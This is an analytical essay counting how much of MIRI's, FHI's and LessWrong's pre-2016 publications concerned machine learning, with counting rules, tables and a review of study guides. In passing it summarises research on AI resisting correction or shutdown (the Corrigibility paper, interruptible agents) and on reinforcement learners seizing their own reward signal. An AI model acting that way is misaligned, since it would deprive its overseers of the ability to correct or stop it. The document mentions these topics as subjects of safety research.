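# How much of MIRI's, FHI's and LessWrong's output before 2016 was about machine learning

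## MIRI, FHI and LessWrong, and what counts as machine learning

In the fifteen years before 2016, much of the writing on whether advanced artificial intelligence (AI) might escape human control came from three small, closely connected groups. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit in California, the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) was a research centre at the University of Oxford, and LessWrong is an online forum. Over the same years, machine learning was becoming the dominant approach in AI research. In machine learning, programmers fit a system's behaviour to data or experience instead of writing it out by hand. Nearly every prominent AI system today is built this way.

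Critics say that the people who first worried about AI paid little attention to machine learning. Defenders answer that some of them did work on it, that nobody could have done much more at the time, or that their arguments never depended on it. One can check how much attention they paid using publication lists, study guides, forum posts and reader surveys from the period, but the answer depends a lot on what one counts.

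### The three organisations

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on AI, founded MIRI in July 2000 with Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins. It was called the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence until January 2013, after the idea that self-improving machines might one day change the world faster than people could follow. The dates come from Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, a wiki chronology that cites a source for most of its entries. The founders at first meant to build a superhuman AI themselves, and their tax forms gave the organization's purpose as creating a "Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". The wording changed in 2007, 2010 and 2013, but no version mentions machine learning or any other technique.

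The institute's work changed more than once, so a single count for all these years combines periods in which it did quite different things. In 2001 it launched Flare, a programming language meant to help build AI, and cancelled it in 2003. It ran a yearly public conference, the Singularity Summit, from 2006 to 2012. In 2008 it gave a grant to OpenCog, an open-source attempt at general AI under Ben Goertzel, who was the institute's director of research until 2010. It then sold the conference, took its present name, and announced in April 2013 that it would do less outreach and more mathematics. By that September it had held four workshops on logic, probability and reflection.

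MIRI was never large, and its fundraising drives were for sums that pay for a handful of people. According to Timelines, the investor Peter Thiel matched donations up to $100,000 in the winter of 2005 to 2006, and five years later two other donors, Edwin Evans and Jaan Tallinn, offered to match up to $125,000.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded FHI in 2005, and Oxford closed it in April 2024. Its researchers wrote about AI, but also about pandemics, human enhancement, the ethics of future generations and the theory of probability. This matters for any percentage, since a paper on pandemics isn't evidence that its author neglected machine learning. Before 2016 the institute had at most a couple of dozen staff. Its best-known work from this period is Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), on how a machine much smarter than people might arise and whether anyone could control it.

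Unlike the two institutes, LessWrong has readers and contributors instead of a research staff. Yudkowsky started it in February 2009 and seeded it with his posts from Overcoming Bias, a blog that the economist Robin Hanson had begun in November 2006. Those posts, known as the Sequences, are mostly about how to reason well, with AI as a recurring theme. Anyone could join and write, so the forum's output includes a great deal that neither institute commissioned or would have endorsed.

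MIRI, FHI and LessWrong overlapped heavily. FHI sponsored Overcoming Bias, and Yudkowsky wrote chapters for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a 2008 volume that Bostrom edited with Milan Ćirković. In its own account of 2009, which Timelines quotes, MIRI called LessWrong "a key venue" for recruitment and said that many participants in its visiting fellows programme had first heard of the institute there. The three sets of records are therefore not independent. A post by Yudkowsky may appear on the forum, on MIRI's website and in a book edited by someone at FHI, so adding up the totals will count some work more than once.

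### What critics and defenders say now

The complaint is old, but the statements of it that people now quote are recent. The fullest collection is *Big Picture AI Safety*, a write-up of 17 interviews with AI safety researchers held between March 2023 and February 2024. Asked what mistakes their field had made, nine respondents named too much reliance on abstract theoretical argument, and the write-up gives Yudkowsky's Sequences and Bostrom's *Superintelligence* as the main examples. Four extended the complaint to the research itself, and two of them cited MIRI's reliance on idealised models of agents, such as AIXI, a mathematical description of a perfect learner that no computer could run. Adrià Garriga-Alonso put the general view mildly, saying that "the theory-only projects of the past did not work that well".

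These figures are minimums because the interviewer did not raise every theme with every person. A count of two critics out of 17 does not mean that the other 15 disagreed. The sample is also skewed, because none of the people the interviewer approached at MIRI was available. The write-up describes this as a serious gap, given how many of the other interviewees criticised the institute.

Some respondents complained that early writers were wrong about machine learning, not that they ignored it. Alex Turner objected that Bostrom, in *Superintelligence*, warns against training an AI by reward on the grounds that the AI will come to care about the reward signal itself. Turner thinks this is wrong as a general claim about such training. Jamie Bernardi said that early writers had pictured advanced AI as an agent that learns from reward and reasons its way to general intelligence from first principles,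 whereas current systems get their power from huge amounts of training data. Both may well be right, but a book that argues about training by reward is still partly about machine learning, even if the argument has aged badly.

A second round of argument followed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book in which Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, argue that a superintelligent AI built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. Clara Collier reviewed it for the magazine *Asterisk* in *More Was Possible* (2025). She argues that the book's case has barely changed since about 2008, although the technology has changed completely. She writes that the AI systems in Yudkowsky's old posts were hand-coded, that he saw little potential in deep learning, the branch of machine learning behind today's systems, and that he doubted neural networks for years. In his favour,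 she adds that mainstream AI researchers at the time thought the same and that he has since admitted the mistake.

The first of those concessions is important because, if most of the field shared the doubt, a low share of machine learning in MIRI's output might show only that its people were typical of their time. Collier's evidence is also limited to one author's opinions, chiefly in posts from 2005 to 2008. It does not cover what MIRI's researchers published in 2014 or what anyone at FHI was doing.

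A MIRI staff member and novelist answered her in *Contra Collier on IABIED*. Collier had guessed that Yudkowsky and Soares would call the change of technology unimportant, since they think superintelligence is dangerous however it is built. The author replies, "Yes! Exactly!", and says the book discusses current systems because readers know them and because they show how little their makers understand their inner workings. The author does not dispute what Collier wrote about neural networks, but argues that it never mattered to the book's case.

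Evan Hubinger too accepts the critics' facts, but he offers a different defence in *Big Picture AI Safety*. He said that when people were doing most of this theoretical work, there were no capable general-purpose models to experiment on, so theory was the best anyone could do. It is less clear which years this defence covers. Hubinger said that empirical work had looked much less promising "three, four years ago", which was about 2020 given the date of the interviews, and he joined MIRI some years after 2015. Whether the defence holds for 2010 depends on what other AI researchers were able to do at the time.

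Nobody in these exchanges counted anything, and several of the claims are recollections. The interview respondents gave opinions at least seven years after the period in question. *Contra Collier on IABIED* denies Collier's claim about what Yudkowsky took the core problem to be in 2006, saying "To my memory this was never the argument". Collier's claims are better supported, because readers can check the posts she cites, which are still online. She does misdate the institute's change of name to 2014; it was announced on 30 January 2013.

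A few months after the review, an online discussion of MIRI's 2025 fundraiser showed how unreliable memory can be on this subject. A critic recalled Yudkowsky saying, around 2015 or 2016, that he expected more from symbolic AI, which uses explicit rules and logic written by programmers, than from deep learning. A MIRI employee remembered that Yudkowsky had always been fairly agnostic about how anyone would build advanced AI. In January 2026 the critic found the old comments, saw that the recollection was wrong in important details, and added a warning to it. Yudkowsky's 2008 post *Logical or Connectionist AI?* fits neither memory very well. In it he wrote that traditional symbolic AI would not produce general intelligence on a computer of any size, and he made fun of people who still promoted neural networks as a revolutionary idea after thirty years of disappointment.

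That post is also a reason to be careful about categories. A good deal of AI research, then and now, involves neither neural networks nor logical rules, so a researcher who wasn't working on neural networks wasn't necessarily writing logical rules.

### Machine learning and the subjects next to it

In **machine learning**, a computer works out how to do a task from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. To build a junk-mail filter this way, a programmer could give the computer ten thousand messages that people have already sorted, along with a formula containing many adjustable numbers, and have it change the numbers until the formula sorts the messages as the people did. A filter that blocks any message containing three suspicious words from a programmer's list doesn't use machine learning. Machine learning includes a large family of methods, many of which don't involve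 neural networks.

**Deep learning** is machine learning with neural networks of many layers. Each layer takes the numbers from the previous layer, forms weighted sums of them and passes the results through a simple non-linear function. Training repeatedly adjusts all the weights in whatever direction reduces the error. The idea is decades old, but most of the field adopted it only after 2012, when a deep network beat its rivals by a wide margin in a contest at recognising objects in photographs. It dominated AI research from the mid-2010s. For most of the period from 2000 to 2015, "machine learning" therefore did not chiefly mean deep learning, and it would be unfair to judge a 2007 paper by whether its author predicted the rise of deep learning.

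In **reinforcement learning**, a program called an agent takes an action, observes the result and receives a number, the reward. Nobody gives it correct answers, and it adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. The standard example is a program that learns a video game from the score alone. This is the kind of training Turner and Bernardi were talking about.

**AIXI** is a mathematical idealisation of reinforcement learning, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000 as a definition of perfectly intelligent behaviour. The agent considers every computer program that could be generating what it observes and discards those that don't fit its observations so far. It gives each remaining program of length ℓ bits a weight of 2^−ℓ, so a program ten bits shorter than another counts 1,024 times as much. This weighting formalises a preference for simple explanations.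 The agent then picks the action with the highest expected total reward under the weighted mixture. AIXI learns, since its predictions improve with experience, but no physical machine can compute it, because the list of programs is infinite and there is no general way to tell which of them will ever produce an output. Researchers can prove theorems about AIXI, and they have run greatly simplified approximations of it on small games.

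A related idea is **value learning**, in which an AI infers what people want, for instance from their choices, instead of pursuing a goal fixed in advance. Researchers can study this with a working program and real data, or on paper with an ideal reasoner, and the two kinds of study look very different.

**Decision theory** asks what an agent should do, given what it believes and wants. In easy cases, it should choose the action with the best expected outcome. The question is harder when the agent's choice is linked to something outside the agent. Suppose a program must decide whether to cooperate with an exact copy of itself. On one view, it should refuse out of self-interest whatever the copy does, because it cannot affect the copy. On another view, it should cooperate, because it knows the copy will make the same choice. An AI might actually face this problem, since programs can be copied,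 but the problem doesn't involve learning from data.

**Logical uncertainty** is about how a reasoner should assign probabilities to mathematical statements it has not yet proved or disproved. For example, a long enough calculation would settle whether the trillionth digit of some number is a 7, but before doing it, a sensible person would put the probability at one in ten. Ordinary probability theory has trouble accounting for this because it assumes a reasoner who knows every logical consequence of what it believes, and who would therefore already know the digit. An AI with limited computing time never knows all of those consequences.

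MIRI came to use the name **agent foundations** for decision theory, logical uncertainty and the study of agents that rewrite their own code. In its research agenda, MIRI explained why it thought this mathematics had to come first.

### Three ways of counting

The two respondents who complained about AIXI saw it as an example of how far MIRI was from real AI. A defender could count the same papers as work on reinforcement learning, because AIXI is a reinforcement learner. Both would be honest, but they would be applying different rules. The only solution is to set the rules beforehand and report the result under each.

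The **narrow count** includes only works that train, test or analyse learning methods that machine learning researchers were using at the time. The works need not include experiments or involve neural networks. A proof about how fast a common algorithm learns would count, and so would a 2006 paper on a method that has since gone out of fashion.

The **middle count** adds formal work on idealised learning agents, such as reinforcement learners, AIXI and value learners. The **wide count** adds works that discuss machine learning in substance without doing it, such as forecasts and surveys. This excludes the many essays that mention machine learning only in passing. A usable test is whether cutting the passages on machine learning would remove a main part of the work's argument.

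A paper on an AI that works out what its owner wants by watching what the owner chooses could be written in several ways.

| How the authors write the paper | Narrow | Middle | Wide |
|---|---|---|---|
| They train a program on recorded choices and test its guesses on new ones | yes | yes | yes |
| They prove a theorem about an ideal agent, with unlimited computing power, that infers wishes from choices | no | yes | yes |
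| They review how well existing learning methods infer wishes and predict when these will be good enough | no | no | yes |
| They ask how the AI should choose once it knows the owner's wishes, if the owner can predict its choice | no | no | no |

The rows cover nearly the same topic, so a reader might not be able to tell from a title or abstract which row a paper belongs in. Each count includes the one before it, so the share can only stay the same or rise as the rule loosens. A large gap between the narrow and middle figures means the organisation thought about learning mainly in terms of ideal agents. A large gap between the middle and wide figures means it mostly wrote about machine learning without doing research in it.

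Most of agent foundations belongs in the last row, because the dispute is about what these people paid attention to at the time. A theory of rational choice could matter a great deal to a learning machine later on, but if we counted everything that might one day bear on machine learning, we would have to count most of mathematics.

The middle rule is the most debatable. Readers who find AIXI too remote from practice will prefer the narrow figure. But Hutter's theory came out of academic AI research, and quite a few people whom everyone would call machine learning researchers have written similar papers. Excluding all such work would hold MIRI and FHI to a stricter standard than universities.

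### Shares of papers, authors and attention

The percentage also depends on what is counted. If an institute with ten authors publishes 40 works and 8 are about machine learning, then machine learning makes up 20 percent of its output. If one author wrote all 8, only 10 percent of its authors wrote about machine learning. If those 8 works received 2,000 of the institute's 100,000 readings, they account for 2 percent of its readers' attention. These numbers are invented, but the pattern is realistic, and a defender could accurately quote 20 percent while a critic quotes 2 percent.

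The share depends just as much on which works are counted. MIRI published a long series of conversations with outside experts, and Timelines counts 75 of them in 2013 and 2014 alone. Adding 75 interviews to the imaginary institute's 40 works would lower its machine learning share from 20 percent to 7 if none of them were about machine learning, and raise it to 33 percent if 30 were, though the institute's own research would be the same in both cases. An interview is evidence that somebody at MIRI wanted to hear about a subject, but it is much weaker evidence than a paper. Length causes a similar problem, because a list counts *Superintelligence* and a two-page comment as one item each.

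Attention is the hardest of the three to measure, and it may be the one the critics care about most. When people say that the early AI safety community ignored machine learning, they often mean that a newcomer could read what everyone was reading and learn nothing about it. A publication list cannot show whether this is true, because much of what drew people in was not research. Between 2010 and 2015, for example, Yudkowsky published a very long piece of fan fiction, *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, and according to Timelines, several of MIRI's larger donors first came across the institute through it. Votes and comments on each LessWrong post give a rough idea of what readers noticed there, but there is much less evidence for MIRI and FHI.

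## MIRI's publications, 2001 to 2015

MIRI's public list of publications has 84 articles under the year headings up to 2015. None of them reports training, testing or analysing a learning method that machine learning researchers were using at the time. Six are formal work on idealised learning agents, and three more discuss machine learning at some length. The share of machine learning is therefore 0 percent on the narrow count, 7 percent on the middle count and 11 percent on the wide count. Sorting the doubtful papers differently could lower the wide figure to 6 percent or raise it to 19 percent, but no reasonable sorting makes machine learning one of MIRI's main subjects.

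### What the 84 articles are about

The headings cover 10 articles for 2001 to 2009, 10 for 2010, 3 for 2011, 8 for 2012, 22 for 2013, 17 for 2014 and 14 for 2015. Nearly two thirds of these articles are from the last three years, so any overall percentage mostly reflects MIRI's work after it turned to mathematics.

The table below gives each article one subject. Papers close to machine learning are classified by their abstracts or full texts where possible. The rest are classified by their titles, most of which are clear enough, such as *Economic Implications of Software Minds*.

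| Subject | 2001–2009 | 2010–2012 | 2013–2015 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting and strategy | 3 | 13 | 15 | 31 |
| Logic and self-reference | 0 | 0 | 21 | 21 |
| Decision and game theory | 0 | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| Ethics | 4 | 3 | 3 | 10 |
| Ideal learning agents | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| Machine learning, discussed but not done | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Other | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| All | 10 | 21 | 53 | 84 |

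Forecasting and strategy is the largest group. It includes attempts to predict when advanced AI will arrive, essays on what would happen if people could copy minds as software, a model of an arms race between AI developers, and two long historical case studies of how scientists handled earlier dangerous technologies. The group also includes MIRI's bibliographies and its 2014 research agenda, because they describe the field or lay out plans instead of reporting results.

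MIRI published no papers on logic before 2013 and 21 from 2013 to 2015. Many of them concern a problem that Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). Suppose an AI will build a successor only if it can prove that whatever the successor proves to be safe really is safe. Martin Löb's 1955 theorem implies that a consistent formal system cannot prove this about its own proofs in general. The AI therefore can't approve even an exact copy of itself, let alone an improved version. This is a serious problem for anyone who expects AI systems to rewrite their own code and to rely on proof when they do, but it does not involve fitting anything to data.

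The ten papers on decision and game theory include Yudkowsky's *Timeless Decision Theory* (2010) and two papers on programs that read each other's source code before deciding whether to cooperate. They also include *Corrigibility* (2014), on how to design an agent that has no incentive to stop people from correcting it or switching it off. The ethics papers are mostly about which goals a very powerful AI should have. Three articles fit none of these subjects: Yudkowsky's chapter on the design of a general intelligence, his chapter on cognitive biases, and a paper on selecting human embryos for intelligence.

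Ten of the 84 publications have a co-author from FHI (Nick Bostrom, Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg or Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh). None of the ten is included in any of the three counts. Six are about forecasting and strategy, including the arms race model and two reviews of past predictions about AI, and a seventh is the embryo paper.

### Ideal learners

Six papers are in the middle count because they concern AIXI or similar ideal agents. Machine learning researchers treated such work as part of their field. In *On the Computability of AIXI*, Leike and Hutter (2015) start by asking how one could solve "the machine learning and the artificial intelligence problem" with infinite computation, and name AIXI among the proposed answers. Hutter still described AIXI as a reinforcement learning agent ten years later in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and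 Hutter, 2025), a paper on AIXI's shortcomings as a model of agents that are part of their own environment. But readers have a good reason to keep this work out of the narrow count, since Leike and Hutter also prove that no finite computation can approximate AIXI itself, though one can approximate a version that falls short of the best possible reward by an arbitrarily small margin.

The clearest case is Daniel Dewey's *Learning What to Value* (2011). Dewey objects that extremely intelligent reinforcement learners would pursue only reward, rather than what people want. He proposes value learners instead, which have a set of candidate goals, a probability for each, and a rule for what counts as evidence about them. Suppose a household robot assigns a 60 percent probability to its owner wanting the house warm and 40 percent to the owner wanting to save fuel. It scores each possible action under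 both goals, averages the scores using those probabilities as weights, and takes the action with the highest average. If the owner turns the thermostat down, the robot raises the probability that the owner wants to save fuel.

This is a formal proposal about an idealised learner, so it belongs in the middle count, not the narrow one. It draws little on the research literature on learning. Two of its eight references are to Hutter, one is to a standard AI textbook, and none is to a machine learning journal or conference. Curt Welch complained at the time, in a newsgroup reply to Tyler (2011), that a draft of the paper was entirely about reinforcement learning machines but cited no work from that field.

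Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, wrote two of the six, both in 2012. He comes closer to practical methods than Dewey does. In *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors*, he observes that translation programs became more accurate when they learned from large samples of human language instead of following experts' rules, and suggests that statistical algorithms might learn human values in the same way. But an AI would need to be powerful to do this, and it would be dangerous until it had learned those values. He proposes starting with an agent that only watches people and reports a model of the world, including what each person values. A second agent then acts, using that model to work out its goal.

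The first agent builds its model by searching for the single program that best explains what it has seen. A program q of length |q| bits has prior probability 4^−|q|, and the agent multiplies this by the probability that q would produce the observed history. Hibbard proves that the search always ends. One candidate program stores the whole history as a table, so it reproduces the history with certainty, and if it is n bits long it scores 4^−n. Every longer program has a smaller prior and so scores less, which means the agent only has to check programs of up to n bits. The proof is correct, but the method is impractical, because even a 1,000-bit table would leave more than 10^301 programs to check.

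Hibbard's companion paper, *Decision Support for Safe AI Design*, uses the same watching agent to build a simulated world where designers could try out an AI and inspect the future it would bring about. He describes the display in some detail, borrowing from his own software for visualising weather forecasts, and ends by saying it would be useful to find feasible ways to compute what he has defined. Each paper meets the middle rule but not the narrow one.

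MIRI researchers Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor wrote the 2015 paper on AIXI, *Reflective variants of Solomonoff induction and AIXI*. Their conference slides begin with the question of what it means to learn optimally in the real world. They call Solomonoff induction and AIXI the closest thing to a definition of optimal learning. Solomonoff induction, the predicting half of AIXI, weighs programs by their length but doesn't choose actions. The researchers also point out that AIXI has a basic flaw because it can't correctly model a world that contains another AIXI. It assumes that some computer program generates everything it observes, but no program can compute AIXI.

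Their repair gives every machine access to an oracle, an imaginary device that can be asked whether the probability that some machine outputs 1 is greater than p. The oracle answers at random when the probability is exactly p, which prevents a paradox. Suppose a machine asks whether its own probability of outputting 1 is greater than 1/2, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. A definite yes or no would always be false. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the machine outputs 1 half the time, so the probability is exactly 1/2 and the oracle has made no mistake. With such an oracle, versions of AIXI can reason about one another.

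This paper is hard to classify by subject. Its techniques come from the theory of computation and resemble those in the logic papers, but it tries to define an ideal learner, so it goes in the middle count.

The remaining two are Peter de Blanc's *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2009) and Soares's *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models* (2015). De Blanc studies whether an agent of AIXI's general type can calculate the expected value of its actions. Soares asks how an agent could learn about a world that contains it. Both papers are less clearly about machine learning than Dewey's, because learning is the background to their results more than the subject.

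### Papers that discuss machine learning

Soares's *The Value Learning Problem* (2015) is the hardest to classify. MIRI published it in January 2015 as the last of six reports explaining its research agenda, according to MIRI's *New report* (2015). Soares argues that nobody can write by hand a formal rule for recognising a cat in a video, but that people can train a system to recognise cats. Perhaps they could also train a system to recognise good outcomes from labelled examples. He then considers what might go wrong.

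One of Soares's examples is an old machine learning story about a program trained to pick out photographs of woods with a tank hidden in them. It did very well, even on photographs its makers had held back for testing, but failed on new ones. The makers had photographed the empty woods on a sunny day and the tanks on a cloudy day, so the program had learned to measure brightness. Soares expects the same kind of mistake with values. If the training examples show happy people and suffering people, but no machines that imitate happiness, the system may rate the imitations as highly as happy people.

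In another example, an AI learns to make diamond. Its programmers label training examples by counting carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. Later the AI works out a better theory of physics, in which the basic objects are protons, neutrons and electrons. It can no longer find anything in its model that matches "carbon atom", so its goal loses its meaning. Soares also discusses inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program infers what someone wants from their behavior. He objects that existing versions define preferences over what a person observes instead of what actually happens.

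All this is clearly about machine learning, and it makes up nearly all of Soares's paper. But the paper has no experiments, theorems or equations, and only one of its twenty references is to a machine learning conference, so it goes in the wide count. A reader could reasonably move it to the middle count, because the rule for that count gives value learners as an example. The rule also requires formal work, though, and Soares mostly lists questions that someone would still have to formalise.

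Kaj Sotala's *Concept Learning for Safe Autonomous AI* (2015) is a short workshop paper on a related problem. People want an AI to respect things like well-being and rights, which nobody can define exactly. In the abstract, which he posted on LessWrong in *My new paper*, Sotala reviews evidence that the human brain forms its concepts with a fairly small set of mechanisms, and suggests that an AI built on similar mechanisms might learn similar concepts. The paper counts as machine learning under the wide rule because its proposal is about how a machine should learn, though much of the discussion is about brains.

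The workshop paper also led towards practical work. For a later project under a recommended grant of $20,000, Sotala planned both experiments and a literature review. Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Kaj Sotala*, quotes the project summary, which lists deep learning as a particular interest. Those plans came after the workshop paper, which was not itself experimental.

The last of the three is *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013), a survey by Katja Grace, then a visiting fellow at MIRI. Grace collected data on how fast algorithms had improved because she wanted to know how fast an AI might improve itself once its intelligence depended on software. Machine learning is one of the six domains and takes up about ten of the report's fifty pages. The others are logic puzzles known as satisfiability problems, chess and Go, factoring large numbers, physics simulations and operations research.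 For machine learning, Grace compiled other people's results on transcribing speech, parsing sentences, translating, and recognising faces and objects, and did not run any learning systems herself.

Grace concluded that gains in accuracy had mostly been slowing. Programs that parse sentences, for instance, reached 90 percent accuracy in 1992 and only about 93 percent by 2008. She added that some vision tasks had recently progressed faster. She also included a 2013 email from Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, about the image recognition contest that Geoffrey Hinton's team had won in October 2012. LeCun called the win "the recent defining moment in computer vision" and said that Hinton's team had an error rate of 15 percent when everyone else had 25. A MIRI report therefore recorded the start of the deep learning boom within about a year, but only as an anecdote on the last two pages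 of its survey, and Grace's summary for machine learning still emphasized diminishing returns. When AI Impacts, a project that studies the future of AI, later reproduced the findings, it warned that machine learning in particular seemed to have progressed faster since 2013.

Whether Grace's survey counts depends on how one applies the test of removing the machine learning passages. Without them, the survey would keep five of its six areas and most of its conclusions, but it would lose the only area where progress was clearly slowing. The wide rule explicitly includes surveys, so the paper stays in the count.

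### Why labels mislead

Only six of the 84 entries on MIRI's list carry a subject code from arXiv, an online archive where researchers post papers, so the codes can't be used to sort the whole list. Only one of the six has the code for machine learning. *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and The Benford Test* (Garrabrant, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2015) has that code, and it is about logical uncertainty.

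The test in the title is named after Benford's law, which describes how often each digit comes first in many kinds of numbers. If a sequence contains numbers far too large to write out, there is still a definite answer to whether each one begins with 1. A reasoner without time to calculate that answer should give a probability of about 30 percent, because that is how often numbers of this kind begin with 1. The paper describes an algorithm whose probabilities converge to the right frequency whenever the true and false answers look like the tosses of a biased coin.

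The paper's label is understandable, because its algorithm improves with experience in a sense and one section is headed "A Learning Algorithm". But its examples are mathematical sentences, and its result is a proof about behaviour in the limit, not about a method that people were using to learn from data. The main sort puts it under logic. Someone who relied on the labels would find only one machine learning paper in fifteen years, this one, and would miss Dewey's paper, both of Hibbard's and the one on AIXI.

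Searching for keywords is no better. Muehlhauser and Helm (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, mention reinforcement learning in a note about what they mean by an advanced AI's goals. They mean the goals of a future design, which would refer to states of the world, and not those of "today's reinforcement learning agents", which might seize control of their own reward and might never become superintelligent. A search would count this note as attention to machine learning, although it gives a reason for leaving existing systems out.

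### The shares by period

| Period | Articles | Narrow | Middle | Wide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001–2009 | 10 | 0 | 1 (10%) | 1 (10%) |
| 2010–2012 | 21 | 0 | 3 (14%) | 3 (14%) |
| 2013–2015 | 53 | 0 | 2 (4%) | 5 (9%) |
| All years | 84 | 0 | 6 (7%) | 9 (11%) |

The middle share is lowest in the last period, when machine learning was growing fastest elsewhere. The fall depends on very few papers, so it should not be given much weight. Two of the three papers for 2010 to 2012 are by Hibbard, who did not work at MIRI. Without them, the middle share for those years is 1 in 19, or 5 percent, and the fall almost disappears. The rest of the list changed much more. Forecasting and strategy fell from 62 percent of the articles to 28 percent, while logic and decision theory together rose from 10 percent to 55 percent. MIRI's work became much more technical after 2012, but the new technical work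 was not about learning.

One could fairly leave essays on ethics or on the economics of copied minds out of the denominator. If we keep only the 37 papers on logic, decisions and ideal learners, the 6 on ideal learners make up 16 percent, and the narrow count is still zero.

Counting authors also gives a higher figure. The 84 articles have 47 authors, and 8 of them, or 17 percent, wrote or co-wrote something in the wide count. The figure is higher partly because many people appear on the list only once.

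### Moving the doubtful papers

Each paper accounts for a little over one percentage point, so a few disputed classifications can double a small share. The next table compares the main sort with a strict one and a generous one.

| Sort | Narrow | Middle | Wide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 0 | 4 (5%) | 5 (6%) |
| Main | 0 | 6 (7%) | 9 (11%) |
| Generous | 1 (1%) | 12 (14%) | 16 (19%) |

The strict sort removes four papers. It leaves out de Blanc's 2009 paper because it is more about calculating value than about learning, and Soares's paper on world-models because it mainly poses problems. It also leaves out Grace's survey because four fifths of it is about other algorithms, and Sotala's paper because so much of it is about the human brain.

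The generous sort moves *The Value Learning Problem* from the wide count to the middle one. It also adds the Benford paper and three others as formal work on learners. One is de Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011), which introduced the problem behind Soares's diamond example. Another, by Fallenstein and Nisan Stiennon, is about agents that are unsure which goal is right. The third is Fallenstein and Soares's 2014 paper on self-reference in agents that are part of their environment. Grace's survey enters even the narrow count, because this sort treats compiling real systems' test results as a way of analysing them. That is a stretch, since she compares scores over time without examining how any of the methods work.

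Three more papers are only in the wide count. *Exploratory Engineering in AI* (2014), by Luke Muehlhauser and Hibbard, discusses what researchers can find out about future AI from theoretical models. *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*, the research agenda by Soares and Fallenstein, has a section of about a page on value learning. The third paper is the agenda's annotated bibliography.

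Even by these criteria, more than four fifths of the articles are about something other than machine learning. Whether MIRI published any machine learning research before 2016 depends only on how Grace is classified. The claim that its researchers never thought about learning is false under all three ways of sorting the articles, because work by Dewey, Hibbard, and Fallenstein and her co-authors stays in the middle count each time.

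### What the list leaves out

MIRI put its publication list together afterwards and has changed it since. It edited *The Value Learning Problem* and the Benford paper in 2016, according to *Revisions*, its page recording substantial edits to its papers. That page lists seven authors for the Benford paper, while the publication list has six. In July 2016 MIRI renamed its 2014 agenda to distinguish it from a newer one on machine learning. Four articles under the headings up to 2015 have a later year in their citations, because MIRI cites the version that came out in a book or at a conference. Counting by citation year would leave 80 articles and make the wide share 10 percent.

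MIRI numbered its technical reports, so gaps in the numbering can show whether it dropped any from the list. The numbers run to 10 for 2013, 8 for 2014 and 11 for 2015. Of those 29 reports, 28 are on the list. Only number 5 for 2013 is missing, and MIRI may never have issued it. The years before 2013 can't be checked this way, and the list has only ten articles from the nine years from 2001 to 2009.

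The entries also vary greatly in length, from Yudkowsky's book-length *Creating Friendly AI* (2001) to a one-page note by Fallenstein from 2013. Of the 84, 42 appeared in a journal or book or at a conference or workshop, and the other 42 are working papers, drafts, notes and reports that MIRI or the authors put online themselves. Among the first 42, the middle share is 10 percent and the wide share is 14 percent, somewhat higher than in the whole list. MIRI's many short notes on logic therefore lower its machine learning share. Including four books from 2013 to 2015, which are listed separately, would lower it slightly further, since none is mainly about machine learning.

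A bigger gap is that MIRI's list omits blog posts and unpublished work. *Concept Safety*, which Sotala posted on LessWrong in April 2015, began a series about giving AI systems humanlike concepts. The site files the post under machine learning, and it drew a long discussion, but it isn't on MIRI's list. The list also omits the institute's dozens of interviews with outside experts and any private research. A zero on the narrow count therefore means only that MIRI listed no such papers, and people there may still have trained models.

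The cut-off also matters because the list changes quickly after 2015. The twelve articles for 2016 include a new research agenda, *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, in which Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016) survey eight research areas and ask how to keep learning systems working for their operators as they become more capable. Another of the twelve, *Safely Interruptible Agents* by Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong, analyses standard reinforcement learning methods and would count under the narrow rule.

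## MIRI's study guides and research agenda, 2013 to 2015

In January 2013 MIRI staff member Louie Helm posted a list of 22 university subjects for future researchers to study, one of which was machine learning. Nate Soares replaced the list in November 2014 with a research guide that had no entry for machine learning. A month later Soares and Benja Fallenstein published MIRI's technical agenda, in which 3 of the 15 open problems concern learning from examples or from people's behaviour.

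These documents are better evidence of what MIRI intended than its publication list, because Helm, Soares and Fallenstein gave reasons for their choices and readers argued with them in public. The reading lists probably also influenced who joined. Soares wrote that Helm's list had started him toward becoming a MIRI researcher. He told readers that studying his own guide and then doing well at MIRI's workshops was perhaps the shortest way to a job there, and someone who followed that advice at the end of 2014 could have joined without ever training a model.

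### Helm's course list

In *Course recommendations for Friendliness researchers*, Helm admits that he once thought Friendliness research was a programming problem. (MIRI called an AI "Friendly" if its goals were good for people.) He now thought it was "mostly a math problem", because nobody had yet formalised most of the theory behind self-reference, decision theory and general AI. He usually advised people to study mathematics and theoretical computer science, and his list recommends courses at four universities, online courses and textbooks for doing so.

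The subjects are in a deliberate order, starting with cognitive science and the psychology of bias, then programming, logic and algorithms, then three courses on probability and statistics. Machine learning is seventeenth and artificial intelligence eighteenth. Under machine learning, Helm mentions clustering, which sorts unlabelled data into groups, and mixture models, which describe data as a blend of several simple distributions. He likes that these techniques give precise definitions of ideas that are confused in ordinary English. For instance, a mixture model gives an exact meaning to the claim that a population contains three kinds of thing.

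Helm is less encouraging about artificial intelligence. He says the mainstream field has many useful techniques but no general ones, so students will have to return to mathematics and build their own methods. On the list, machine learning is a step toward the last four subjects, which are incompleteness, metamathematics, model theory and category theory.

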